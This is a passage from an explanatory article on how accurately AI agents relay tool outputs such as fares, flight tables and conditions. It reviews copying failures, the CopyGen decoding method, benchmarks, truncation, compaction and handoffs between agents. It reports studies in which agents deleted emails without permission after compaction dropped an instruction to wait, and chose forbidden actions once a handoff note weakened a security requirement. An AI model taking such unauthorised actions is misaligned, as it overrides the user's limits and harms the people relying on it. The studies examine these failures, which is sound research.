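The averages combine two different failures. In some runs the model reproduced a good part of the list, but at the longest length, 500 numbers, even the best run contained only 271. In other runs the code contained none of the numbers, which happened in 45% of runs with 300 numbers and 56.5% of runs with 500. Such code could still run without an error and produce the wrong total.

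Haque and colleagues suggest several causes. Training minimises the average error per token, and does not require any one long output to be perfect. If each token has a small independent chance ε of being wrong, the chance that T tokens are all right is

(1 − ε)ᵀ

If a model miscopies one token in a thousand and the errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of copying 1,000 tokens without error and a 0.7% chance of copying 5,000. The paper also points out that models split long numbers into several tokens, which creates more chances for error, and that later training rewards concise answers, which may lead a model to shorten a long list. The experiment tested none of these explanations.

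The first explanation cannot account for the results on its own. In about 200 runs with 100 numbers each, gpt-oss-120b missed none of the roughly 20,000 numbers. A slip rate as high as one in 5,000 would very probably have shown up, and even at that rate about 94% of the 300-number lists should have been perfect. None of them were, so the rate of missing numbers must have risen as the lists grew. Haque and colleagues think the models lost track of which numbers they had already written, but a cap on input or output length could also have produced such a sharp drop. They could not rule out truncation because they did not analyse the raw outputs. Their search also counted reformatted numbers as missing and did not check the order of the numbers.

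The study gives solid evidence that these systems, as the researchers ran them, could not be trusted to copy 300 long numbers accurately, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Adding a way to copy

Researchers built explicit copy mechanisms before transformers became standard. Pointer networks, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2015, produce an output by pointing at positions in the input. CopyNet (2016) and pointer-generator networks (2017) combined pointing with ordinary word prediction, so a summariser could copy an unfamiliar name from the article and generate the rest of the sentence. These mechanisms largely fell out of use once attention gave models another way to draw on their input.

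Godey and Artzi brought the idea back in October 2026. Their models have a second output component that assigns a probability to each earlier position in the text. The final probability of a token v mixes the two components:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

At each step, the model computes a new λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the copy component's weight. Suppose ordinary prediction gives the first piece of a price a probability of 0.5 and the copy component gives it 0.95. If λ is 0.8, the mixed probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86.

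One test hid a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler and asked the model to retrieve it. With the copy component, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.7 to 54.8. For a version whose attention reached back only 256 tokens, the score rose from 14.3 to 99.4. But the copy component only makes the right token more likely, and the developer has to train the model from scratch with it.

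### CopyGen: checking a copy token by token

CopyGen works during decoding, when software turns the model's scores for every possible next token, called logits, into text. It doesn't change the model itself. Zhang, Gao and colleagues designed CopyGen after finding two main kinds of copying error (*When Copying Is Hard*, 2026). The model either replaces a token mid-passage with a plausible wrong one, called a drift, or copies past the point where the passage should end, called an overrun.

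At each step, CopyGen measures the grounding length, which is the length of the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also appears unbroken in the source. If this is below five tokens, the model generates text as usual. This minimum prevents a common word or a comma from triggering a copy.

If the grounding is long enough, a small trained network called the trigger determines whether to copy or continue generating as usual. Its inputs are the grounding length and the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits. If the trigger selects copying, another small network proposes how many source tokens to copy.

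CopyGen then runs the proposed tokens through the model and calculates a margin for each:

margin = logit of the source token − highest logit of any other token

A positive margin means the model would have chosen the source token. Zhang and colleagues found that most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while errors clustered near zero. In a drift, the correct token scored slightly below its rival. In an overrun, the next source token still scored slightly above the alternative when the copy should have ended. A third trained network therefore adjusts the margin up or down, based on the hidden state and the margin itself. CopyGen accepts the proposed tokens in order until it reaches one whose corrected margin is zero or less, then discards that token and the rest.

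Take the airline's notice, "Fare includes taxes. Baggage fees may apply." Suppose the tool result continues with "prices held for 20 minutes", and count each word or full stop as one token. The assistant has written "Fare includes taxes. Baggage", so the grounding length is five, and CopyGen proposes the next five tokens. The logits and corrections here are invented:

| Source token | Its logit | Strongest rival | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Decision |
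|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fees | 18.0 | "charges", 15.5 | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 | Accept |
| may | 16.2 | "will", 16.6 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +0.7 | Accept |
| apply | 19.0 | "be", 14.0 | +5.0 | 0 | +5.0 | Accept |
| . | 17.5 | "to", 15.0 | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 | Accept |
| prices | 14.8 | end of answer, 14.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 | Reject |

The accepted text is "fees may apply." Without the correction, the model would have written "Baggage fees will apply", a costly drift for a traveller whose ticket includes a bag, and the last row would have been an overrun. In a real case, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" because the margin for the correct token fell just below zero, and the correction restored "IPv".

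Zhang and colleagues tested CopyGen on four tasks: extracting clauses from contracts into a structured format, quoting evidence from scientific articles, explaining and then reproducing a piece of code, and copying a long random key. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, ignoring blank lines and similar harmless spacing differences. Every column except the last shows averages over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B.

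| Task | Unaided | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen | DeepSeek V4 Pro, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 56.0 |
| Articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 77.2 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 97.4 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 99.2 |

CopyGen helped most when copying itself was the hard part, as with keys and quotations. It also raised average speed about fifteenfold, because the software can output a whole verified passage in one step. On contracts, CopyGen helped little, while ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the task helped a lot. Many of the contract failures therefore probably came from errors in choosing which clauses to extract, finding where they began or formatting them. CopyGen raised the fine-tuned models' scores by less than a point on everything except random keys.

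Most of the gain comes from the learned correction. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.5%, compared with 60.3% unaided and 77.0% with the full method. A decoder that allowed only continuations found in the source averaged 51.6% over the three models, compared with 51.9% unaided. It scored zero on contracts because the clauses had to sit inside a structured format that the source did not contain. A rule that copied the longest matching passage averaged 26.3%. Restricting the model to source text guarantees that its words appear in the source, but it doesn't ensure that the copied passage starts and ends in the right place.

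CopyGen does not guarantee an exact copy either, since its trained networks can make the wrong correction. They also work better on some unfamiliar kinds of text than on others. When the researchers trained them only on articles and code, Qwen3-8B scored 16.3% on contracts, the same as without CopyGen. An airline that wanted exact copies of its notices would benefit from training CopyGen on notices and comparing the output with the original.

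### What remains for users of closed models

CopyGen needs the logits to find the strongest rival, the hidden state to calculate the correction, and control over decoding to apply it. A company can therefore use it with an open model on its own servers, but not with a closed model that returns only text. If the closed model's service also reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens, the company could calculate some margins, because the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. It could then flag a doubtful digit, but could not correct it during decoding.

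The effect of rewording a prompt is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for the article task in two ways without changing what they asked for. Unaided Qwen3-8B scored 77.2% with the original wording, 77.9% with one paraphrase and 55.9% with the other. On the code task, it scored 80.4% with the original and 71.2% and 89.5% with the paraphrases. Developers should therefore test a prompt on the kind of material the model will have to copy. Given how models match text, it may also help to label each row of a repetitive list with its date or number and to send long lists in shorter pieces, though none of these studies tested either idea. Schema-constrained output, which forces an answer into a fixed data format, can ensure that a price is a number, but the price may still be wrong.

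Copying with code is more dependable. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping long data in a separate file and having the model write a program that loads it. An assistant with access to a code tool could write a line that takes the airline's notice from the stored tool result and prints it. The model then only has to name the right field. Placeholders that the host application fills in later work the same way. The program's output must go straight to the user, because a model that retypes it in the final answer would again be predicting each character and could miscopy it.

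When the model has to write out the data itself, code can still check the copy. Haque and colleagues suggest counting the items and comparing checksums, which are short values calculated from a text. Changing any character almost always changes the checksum, so it would catch both a dropped night in the hotel list and a changed digit in a fare. If the check fails, the host can ask the model to try again or show the original.

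## Prices, times and other fields in structured results

Tools usually return structured data rather than sentences. A flight search, for example, usually returns a table or JSON, a text format that labels each value and can nest groups of values inside one another, so that a trip contains its flights and each flight contains its times. The model then turns this into prose, a list, a table or new JSON. It can misstate an offer even if it never miscopies a character, because it also has to choose rows, shorten names, round figures, convert units and merge entries that look alike.

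### Which changes alter an offer

A change is harmless if someone who acts on the answer would still pay the same amount for the same thing at the same time. By that test, some ordinary editing is safe and some is not, as these invented examples show:

| In the tool result | In the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Departure 2027-03-14T18:05 | "leaves at 6:05 pm on 14 March" | Harmless |
| Duration 135 minutes | "2 hours 15 minutes" | Harmless |
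| Arrival 00:40 on 15 March | "arrives at 12:40 am" | The traveller may book a hotel for the wrong night |
| Airport LGW (London Gatwick) | "London" | The traveller may go to Heathrow |
| Fare "Economy Light" | "Economy" | Hides a cheaper class of fare that may exclude a bag |
| Room rate 120 EUR | "$140" | The hotel will charge euros, at a rate the tool never gave |
| One flight, 12,500 points in one loyalty programme and 15,000 in another | "12,500 points" | A member of the second programme sees a price they can't use |

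Converting durations and converting currencies carry different risks. An hour always has 60 minutes, so the model can convert a duration using only the tool result. Converting euros to dollars requires an exchange rate, and if no tool supplied one, the model has to take it from memory. The dollar figure is then an embellishment as well as an altered value.

### A travel agent tested on frozen flight data

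In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, Hoang measured how often such changes happen in a working travel agent. Hoang saved real results from two flight-data services, SerpAPI and Seats.aero, so that every run used the same data and every answer could be checked against a fixed original.

The study ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for 200 trials in all. In three conditions, the model rewrote the flight list as a Markdown table, as JSON, or as JSON using its native setting for schema-constrained output. In the fourth, ordinary code sent the flight data to the user's screen alongside the model's text, without the model rewriting the data.

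Average field fidelity was almost the same in the three rewritten formats, between 0.87 and 0.89. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and the system flagged none of them. The formats differed only on the largest results. Failures there included answers that silently left out rows and connections that broke off because the answer exceeded a streaming limit. The native schema succeeded but took 1.5 times as long.

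The average is hard to interpret because Hoang's scoring gives zero to any answer with the wrong number of rows, however accurate the remaining rows are. Fifty answers that each had about 12% of their fields wrong would average 0.88, and so would 44 perfect answers and six that each dropped a row. A traveller would find small errors in every list if the fields were wrong, but would usually get a perfect list and occasionally one with a flight missing if rows were dropped. The differences on the largest results suggest that dropped rows account for at least part of the loss.

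The fourth condition scored 100% and had 3.8 times lower latency than Markdown. Hoang describes the perfect score as true by construction, because the screen shows the same data the tool returned. The score covers only the data that bypassed the model, so a sentence the model writes above a correct table, such as "the cheapest is $198", can still be wrong.

The study covers one deployment and replaces the traveller's request with a fixed instruction to present the flight list. This isolates the relay step well, but with real requests the model must also decide which flights fit, so the results do not give an error rate for the whole service.

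### Valid JSON with wrong values

The native schema did no better on average, since a schema can fix the format of a price but not its value.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between valid and correct output in 21 models. Each model received a source text, a question and a schema, and had to return matching JSON. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all of which the researchers had converted to text first. The main measure is a strict form of field fidelity:

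value accuracy = values that match the reference answer exactly / values in the reference answer

Output that breaks the schema scores zero. The table shows results for four of the models over all the sources, except that the last column leaves out the meetings:

| Model | Valid under the schema | Value accuracy | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
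| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% |

A host that logged only schema errors would have recorded more than 99% of GPT-5.4's answers as successes, though fewer than half were entirely right. The highest value accuracy of any model was 83.0% on Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings, where the texts were longer. In one example, the output was valid JSON and the value was the right type, but the model listed someone's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

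These percentages overstate how often a model would mislead anyone. "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", as do correct items in a different order. One sample question asks whether two film directors share a nationality, and the reference answer has six values: two names, two nationalities, a yes or no, and a sentence of explanation. Under the formula, a model that got every fact right but worded the explanation differently would score 5 of 6, or 83%. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score rises to 86.9%. Some questions also require the model to combine two passages, so a wrong value may come from poor reasoning. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth in the overall ranking.

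### Longer tables, missing rows

In November 2026, Hoang published *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, a larger experiment on the losses that had shown up in the biggest results. It compared two versions of a flight-search agent in conversations where the user keeps narrowing the search. In the rewriting version, the full list of flights enters the model's context and the model writes out a new table at every turn. In the bypass version, the host stores the list. The model only translates a request such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings, and ordinary code applies the filter and sends the rows to the screen.

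Hoang ran 24 scripted conversations three times through each version, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of 339 scored turns, the rewriting version got 45.7% entirely right and the bypass version 92.3%. An answer with the wrong number of rows again counted as zero. When Hoang scored only the rows that an answer shared with the reference, the two versions reached 82.7% and 98.2%. Most of the gap therefore came from lists with the wrong set of rows. Comparing fields only in the shared rows would mostly miss these errors.

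To test whether length itself was responsible, Hoang took saved results for six routes and gave the agent only the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows. Each short table was the beginning of the longer one, and the request for afternoon departures stayed the same. Every figure below comes from 18 runs:

| Rows in the table | Correct, model rewrites | Correct, bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
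| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

Nearly all the flights in the failed answers were real. With 100 rows for Frankfurt to Bangkok, the model listed 20, 30 and 34 of the 42 correct afternoon flights in three runs. In another conversation it showed 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for afternoon departures, it filtered its own shortened list and returned 45 flights, though only 11 qualified. Altered flight numbers were much rarer, appearing in 25 of 943 answers. In one case BR62 became BR68.

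A traveller is unlikely to notice when the model drops a flight from the table, because the table still looks complete and every fare in it is real. The dropped flights may include the cheapest one.

Other models failed in different ways and at different table lengths. GPT-4o-mini began to break down below 10 rows and often produced malformed JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke down between 10 and 25 rows, and sometimes reported the right number of flights in its summary but left out the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro was perfect up to 25 rows and got half its answers right at 198 rows. Over the full set of conversations, it scored 72.0% when rewriting and 92.6% with the bypass. A more capable model can therefore handle longer tables, but in this case it cost five times as much per turn. All four models were old when the paper appeared, so newer ones may cope with longer tables.

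The bypass still failed on 26 turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 22 of them, the model called the tool with the wrong filter settings, but the rows that reached the screen were accurate. The bypass was also faster, averaging 4.9 seconds a turn compared with 31.7.

The exact figures should be treated with care for several reasons. Hoang is affiliated with AwardWise, the company that runs the agent, and the data suppliers' terms prevent it from publishing the flight data. The reference answers come from the same filter code that the bypass version uses, so a bug in that code would count only against the rewriting version. Hoang reduced this risk by checking by hand all 99 of the rewriting version's failed answers in one set of the table-size tests, but nobody has rebuilt the filter independently. The task also combines choosing flights with writing them out, so the 6% score doesn't measure copying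 alone. These problems are less likely to explain the steady decline with length, since nothing else about the request changed.

### Finding one value in a large result

Many users want a single fact or a total rather than a table. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions of this kind in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. The questions were about real JSON from six online services covering hotels, hotel rooms, rental cars, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. The average result was 24,000 to 74,000 characters long, depending on the service.

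The models answered three kinds of question. Extractive questions ask for one value, such as the area of a hotel room. Filtering questions ask for every entry that meets a condition, such as hotels with free parking. Aggregation questions combine entries, for example by counting or adding them. The models either read the JSON and answered directly, or wrote Python code, which was then run on it. Some prompts included a schema, and some told the model to reason step by step.

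The choice of approach changed accuracy by between 3% and 50%, depending on the model and the question. Overall, 13 of the 15 models did better with code. For extractive questions, however, 10 of them did better by answering directly. The table shows how GPT-4o's answers changed when it switched from answering directly to writing code, with a schema in both cases:

| Question | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
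|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 1% | 14% |
| Filtering | 26% | 8% |
| Aggregation | 40% | 2% |

Code helps most when the model would otherwise have to keep track of many rows, which fits Hoang's results. It is less useful for a single value, partly because the program must make correct assumptions about the data. In one service, for example, every price was text beginning with "USD", so a program that expected a number could fail.

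No model scored above about 77% on the strictest measure, which required the answer to match the correct one except for spacing, capitals, rounding and similar details. Some answers therefore failed only because they contained extra words. Even on the most lenient measure, a model judge that tended to pass wrong answers, every model scored below 90%. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

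Accuracy again fell with longer results, dropping by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large as the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Models also found answers more reliably in records near the end than in those near the beginning.

When Kate and colleagues read 50 failures, they found models taking the right kind of value from the wrong record. For example, a model gave the area of one type of room when asked for the area of another. The tool's labels probably contributed to some errors, since the hotel service had separate fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy".

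Cutting the JSON down to the relevant parts raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points. The researchers used the code behind the correct answers to decide what to keep, so this is an upper limit on what a host could gain. A tool provider could get some of the benefit by returning fewer fields and giving them distinct names.

Models also make errors when reading small tables. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for responses that cited the wrong cell or skipped a row needed for the answer. On one set of questions about Wikipedia tables, the share of responses with such an error ranged from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 14.0% when tables were in JSON, 14.3% in Markdown and 17.5% in comma-separated values (CSV). Telling the model not to omit, miscite or invent anything lowered the JSON rate only to 12.5%.

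These rates include errors in the model's intermediate steps, and 47% of Qwen3-8B's responses with an error still ended in the right answer. The tests also covered only small and mid-sized models. But Yang and colleagues found that after misreading a cell, a model often repeated the mistake because it relied on its own earlier text instead of the table. Hoang's agent similarly relied on its own text when it filtered the 55 flights it had already written.

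### What audits of chatbot prices measure

In the autumn of 2026, several companies checked prices that public chatbots quoted to shoppers. Their results are less useful than the controlled studies for judging how faithfully agents relay tool outputs, although they attracted alarming headlines.

Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, put 220 questions to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. For 86% of the questions, the answers contained a repeatable factual conflict (*Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?*, The News International, 2026). *Study* (Cawley, 2026), an article on the news site Tech.co, reported this as AI shopping assistants being wrong 86% of the time. But one assistant that disagrees with the rest could be enough to create a conflict, so most of the individual answers may have been right.

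Of the 913 price answers that Product.ai could check, 85% matched the current listing, and the wrong ones were off by a median of $300. Product.ai's researchers noted that prices tended to be either exactly right or badly wrong. An expired sale price, a different model of laptop, another seller's offer or a miscopied digit could explain that pattern, but rounding would not.

The audit cannot be used to distinguish these causes because it compares the answer with today's listing rather than the search tool's output. A faithful quotation of last week's page would count as an error, and an assistant that misread an old page could pass by happening to give the current price.

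According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), BeSeenByAI, which sells services that help websites appear in AI answers, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity about 136 companies whose sites showed no price. The assistants had web search on, and about 78.5% of their answers gave a price anyway. The assistants did not necessarily invent these prices, because a third of the answers did not cite the company's own site, and review sites often list prices.

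The company's staff then checked by hand the 38 cases in which the assistants had given different figures:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different company with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same figure | 4 |
| An error in the auditor's own data | 1 |

Only the 10 wrong numbers look like possible copying errors, and any of them could have come from an outdated page instead. For many of the 17 mismatched plans, the assistant may have accurately quoted a different offer, although leaving out the words "billed annually" would still mislead a buyer.

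AIBuilder Marketplace, a software directory, came closer to controlling for time in *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026). It saved vendors' pricing pages on the morning of 1 December and compared them with ChatGPT's answers about the same products. It had usable pages for 17 of 20 answers. In eight of these answers, every amount was on the page, in eight at least one was missing, and in one the amounts matched only in another currency. Nine of the ten amounts in the answer about the web host Kinsta were on the page, but $675 was not.

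AIBuilder Marketplace does not describe the missing amounts as errors. An assistant may have read a different page, seen prices for another region, or divided an annual price by twelve. If a plan costs $120 a year, "$10 a month" is correct arithmetic, but the amount will not appear on a page that lists only the annual price. The comparison also looks only at amounts, so an answer that gave the right price for the wrong plan would pass.

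MediaPost reported on an audit by the company Productrise, which compared prices in Google's ordinary search with those in AI Mode, its conversational version. When the same product appeared in both, it cost 21.6% more on average in AI Mode. PPC Land points out that the figure covers only the first offer each one shows, and users may find cheaper sellers by clicking further. Google replied that both draw on the same shopping database, in a statement quoted in Shopifreaks' *Google AI Mode shows products as more expensive than Google Shopping*. Both prices can therefore be accurate copies, and the difference lies in which seller comes first. Productrise also matched some products poorly, in one case pairing a used item with a new one.

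An outside auditor could test more directly whether an assistant relays prices accurately by publishing a page with a price that no model could guess, asking the assistant for the price, and checking the server's log to see whether it fetched the page. If it did, and the page had never shown any other price, a wrong figure in the answer would be much stronger evidence that the assistant changed it.

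## Omitted caveats and conditions

An answer may omit a condition such as "non-refundable" because the host application removed it before the model wrote the answer, or because the model had it in context and didn't mention it. The user sees the same answer either way, but telling the model to mention conditions can only help if the model has received them.

### Long results that the host cuts

The software that runs an agent limits how much of a tool result enters the model's context, because long results cost money and crowd out other material. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a default limit of 25,000 tokens for results from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. If a successful text result is longer, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives the model the file's location. It does the same with text over 50,000 characters, unless the tool declares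 its own limit, which can be as high as 500,000. When an error message is too long, the model receives only the first and last 5,000 characters, with a note of how many are missing. A sample configuration for OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, stores up to 12,000 tokens per tool output.

Saving the whole result to a file loses nothing, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out, but the model then has to fetch the rest itself, and it may not. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that passes tool results to coding agents in chunks. For two common kinds of request, 28% and 37% of the results were too long for one chunk of 8,000 tokens, but the agents never asked for a second. The logs come from a single product, and agents elsewhere may behave differently, but a host shouldn't assume that a model will read the parts of a result it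 has to request separately.

Which data a cut removes depends on where the data appears in the tool result. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that looks for faults in computer systems. Its host kept only the first 6,000 characters of each tool result. Over 720 runs, the host cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window. In the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while a list later in the text reached it in only 4.7%.

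If a fare tool returned 40 offers of 300 characters each, followed by the fare conditions, the model would receive 20 offers and no conditions under the same rule. It could describe all 20 accurately but would have no information about which were refundable.

Agents can sometimes work around a cut. In a controlled experiment, Sehgal and colleagues used faults that left traces in several tool results. The agent identified the source of the fault in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. On a larger recording from a real system, where the source was harder to spot, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without. These samples are too small to show how much a cut reduces accuracy, but the results fit the researchers' view that a cut does the most harm when the agent cannot get the information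 elsewhere, and a fare condition may well appear in only one place.

Truncation is uncommon in some systems. *TurnCost* (2026) found signs of it in only 0.92% of 56,164 tool outputs from coding agents, but 367 of the 600 runs had at least one such output.

A host that has to shorten tool output can do so in ways that lose less information. Sehgal and colleagues replaced their fixed cutoff with a method that removes whole records and keeps some of every field. Of the seven agent frameworks they surveyed, two had general-purpose truncation methods, both of which ignored the data's structure. One kept the first 500 characters, and the other deleted the middle of any output over 20,000 characters.

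### Limits the tool does not mention

Sometimes the tool's own output omits the caveat. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, it reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched.

Jeffries gave the same search results to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro in two versions, one with the missing details and one without. The table shows how often their answers made a claim that was false or that the evidence could not support, out of 120 answers in each cell:

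| Missing detail | Incomplete wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a long document | 100% | 8% |
| More documents matched than the tool listed | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The clear wording sometimes also included instructions for handling the limitation, so disclosure may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, a provider that writes "showing 3 of 41 offers" instead of "3 offers found" is likely to get more accurate answers with almost no extra effort.

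A checker that compares the answer only with the tool result can't make up for detail missing from that result. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers for the first three kinds of case and showed each one to three model judges. All three judges accepted every answer when given the incomplete wording and rejected every answer when given the clear wording.

### Older results that become summaries

In a long conversation, the host may replace earlier messages and tool results with a summary, a step called compaction. Some hosts shorten each result much sooner. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces most tool results to 50–200 characters, so a note that the agent read 142 lines can replace a file's contents. Shortening results this way and saving large outputs to files extended a typical session from 15–20 turns to 30–40.

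The trouble, as *KVMem* (2026) explains, is that the summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows the next question. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Two different histories can have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose offer A is refundable in H₁ and non-refundable in H₂, but both summaries read "Offer A costs $214.60." If the traveller then asks about refunds, the model can't distinguish the two histories. It has to search again, respond that it can't answer, or guess.

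Researchers have mostly tested compaction on users' instructions rather than on conditions in tool results. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message asked it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

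In larger tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Retention was much higher in the 44 real coding sessions examined in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), where about 81% of the user's constraints survived, or about 75% according to a different model judge. Much of the difference probably comes from the test material. Wang and colleagues usually placed one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated text, and some of their methods were crude, such as keeping only the five most recent turns. In one set of conversations, retention was about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long.

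In the coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A fare condition resembles those instructions because it limits what the traveller can do with a ticket. By analogy, a summary of a flight search would be more likely to keep the price than the refund rule, but none of these studies tested this directly.

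### Chains of agents

A main agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which makes its own tool calls. In Anthropic's system, only the sub-agent's final message returns to the main agent. This keeps dozens of files or search results out of the main conversation. But if the sub-agent leaves out a condition, the main agent can't report it without repeating the search.

If each handoff independently keeps a condition with probability r, the chance that it survives k handoffs is

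rᵏ

If each handoff kept 90% of conditions, about 73% would survive three handoffs. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, which is unlikely, but more handoffs still lose more conditions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through repeated translation and found that longer chains generally distorted them more.

An agent can also mention a condition without conveying that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents invented office tasks in which a rule forbade some action until a requirement was met. In one, a company could not send a document to outsiders without approval from a security review. The first agent noticed that the approval was missing, but the handoff note called the approval a formality, and the agent that received the note asked to send the document.

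The requirement always kept its force when the note carried it over directly. A light summary weakened or lost it in 25% of cases, though the receiving agent still took no forbidden actions. Compression over several steps weakened or lost it in 97.2% of cases, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. The 97.2% figure does not reliably indicate what happens in ordinary chains of agents, because a single model response simulated all the steps and the procedure changed the framing and format as well as the number of steps.

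In one test, when a handoff omitted a requirement, the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Restoring the requirement reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. A travel sub-agent might therefore do better to write "do not book offer A until the traveller accepts that it is non-refundable" than to list "non-refundable" among the ticket's features.

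### Conditions the agent knows but does not mention

An agent may not tell the user what matters even when it has the full information in context. Li, Oh and colleagues studied this in *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) using customer-service tasks, mainly the retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench. They ran five models with and without a "think" tool, which made the agent write a private note before each step.

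The extra thinking lowered the success rate on retail tasks for four of the five models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 73.33% to 65.51%, although its success rate on airline tasks rose from 44% to 52%. More thinking also didn't reliably produce longer replies to the user.

In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose in a pending order, but the store's rules allowed the agent to cancel only the whole order. Without the think tool, GPT-4o explained this, and the customer decided not to cancel. With the tool, GPT-4o never mentioned the rule and asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling the hose, which the customer did. Its private note did not mention the rule either, so the agent may have overlooked it rather than decided it was unimportant.

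Li and colleagues sorted the information an agent should volunteer into five categories. The examples here apply them to air travel:

| Category | What the agent tells the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State correction | Something the user believes is wrong | "The ticket you called refundable is non-refundable" |
| Option | The choices available | "You can keep this flight or move to Tuesday" |
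| Constraint | A rule or limit that affects the choice | "You can only cancel both passengers together" |
| Consequence | What will happen after the decision | "You will get $80 back within a week" |
| Proactive retrieval | Useful data the user did not ask for | "Your booking already includes a bag" |

GPT-4.1 labelled each reply and had to quote the exact words that supported each label. The researchers then matched 214 failed conversations with forced thinking to successful conversations about the same tasks without forced thinking. In each failed conversation, they found the user's last decision before the agent first changed the database. They rewrote the agent's reply at that point to include what only the successful conversation had disclosed, and let the conversation continue. The most common additions were state corrections and constraints, and the least common were options.

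For comparison, they tried making the reply longer without adding facts, adding material from the agent's own private notes, and adding material from the notes of a thinking agent that had succeeded at the task:

| Addition to the reply | First action corrected | Task recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 6.08% | 19.00% |
| The failed agent's own notes | 6.50% | 15.42% |
| Missing information from a successful conversation | 11.74% | 20.25% |
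| Notes from a successful thinking agent | 16.35% | 25.55% |

The first column covers conversations in which the agent's first change to the database was wrong. Supplying the missing information corrected that change about twice as often as adding length alone. This is reasonable evidence that omissions affect what happens next, but the effect is small, with fewer than six extra corrections per 100 errors.

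The 1.25 percentage point difference in final recovery is too small to mean much. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on retail tasks, adding length recovered more conversations than adding the missing information (25.93% against 11.64%). Some recoveries may be due to chance, since a replayed conversation can take a different course. The unaltered conversations count as 0% because they had all failed, so the experiment doesn't show how many would recover if replayed without changes.

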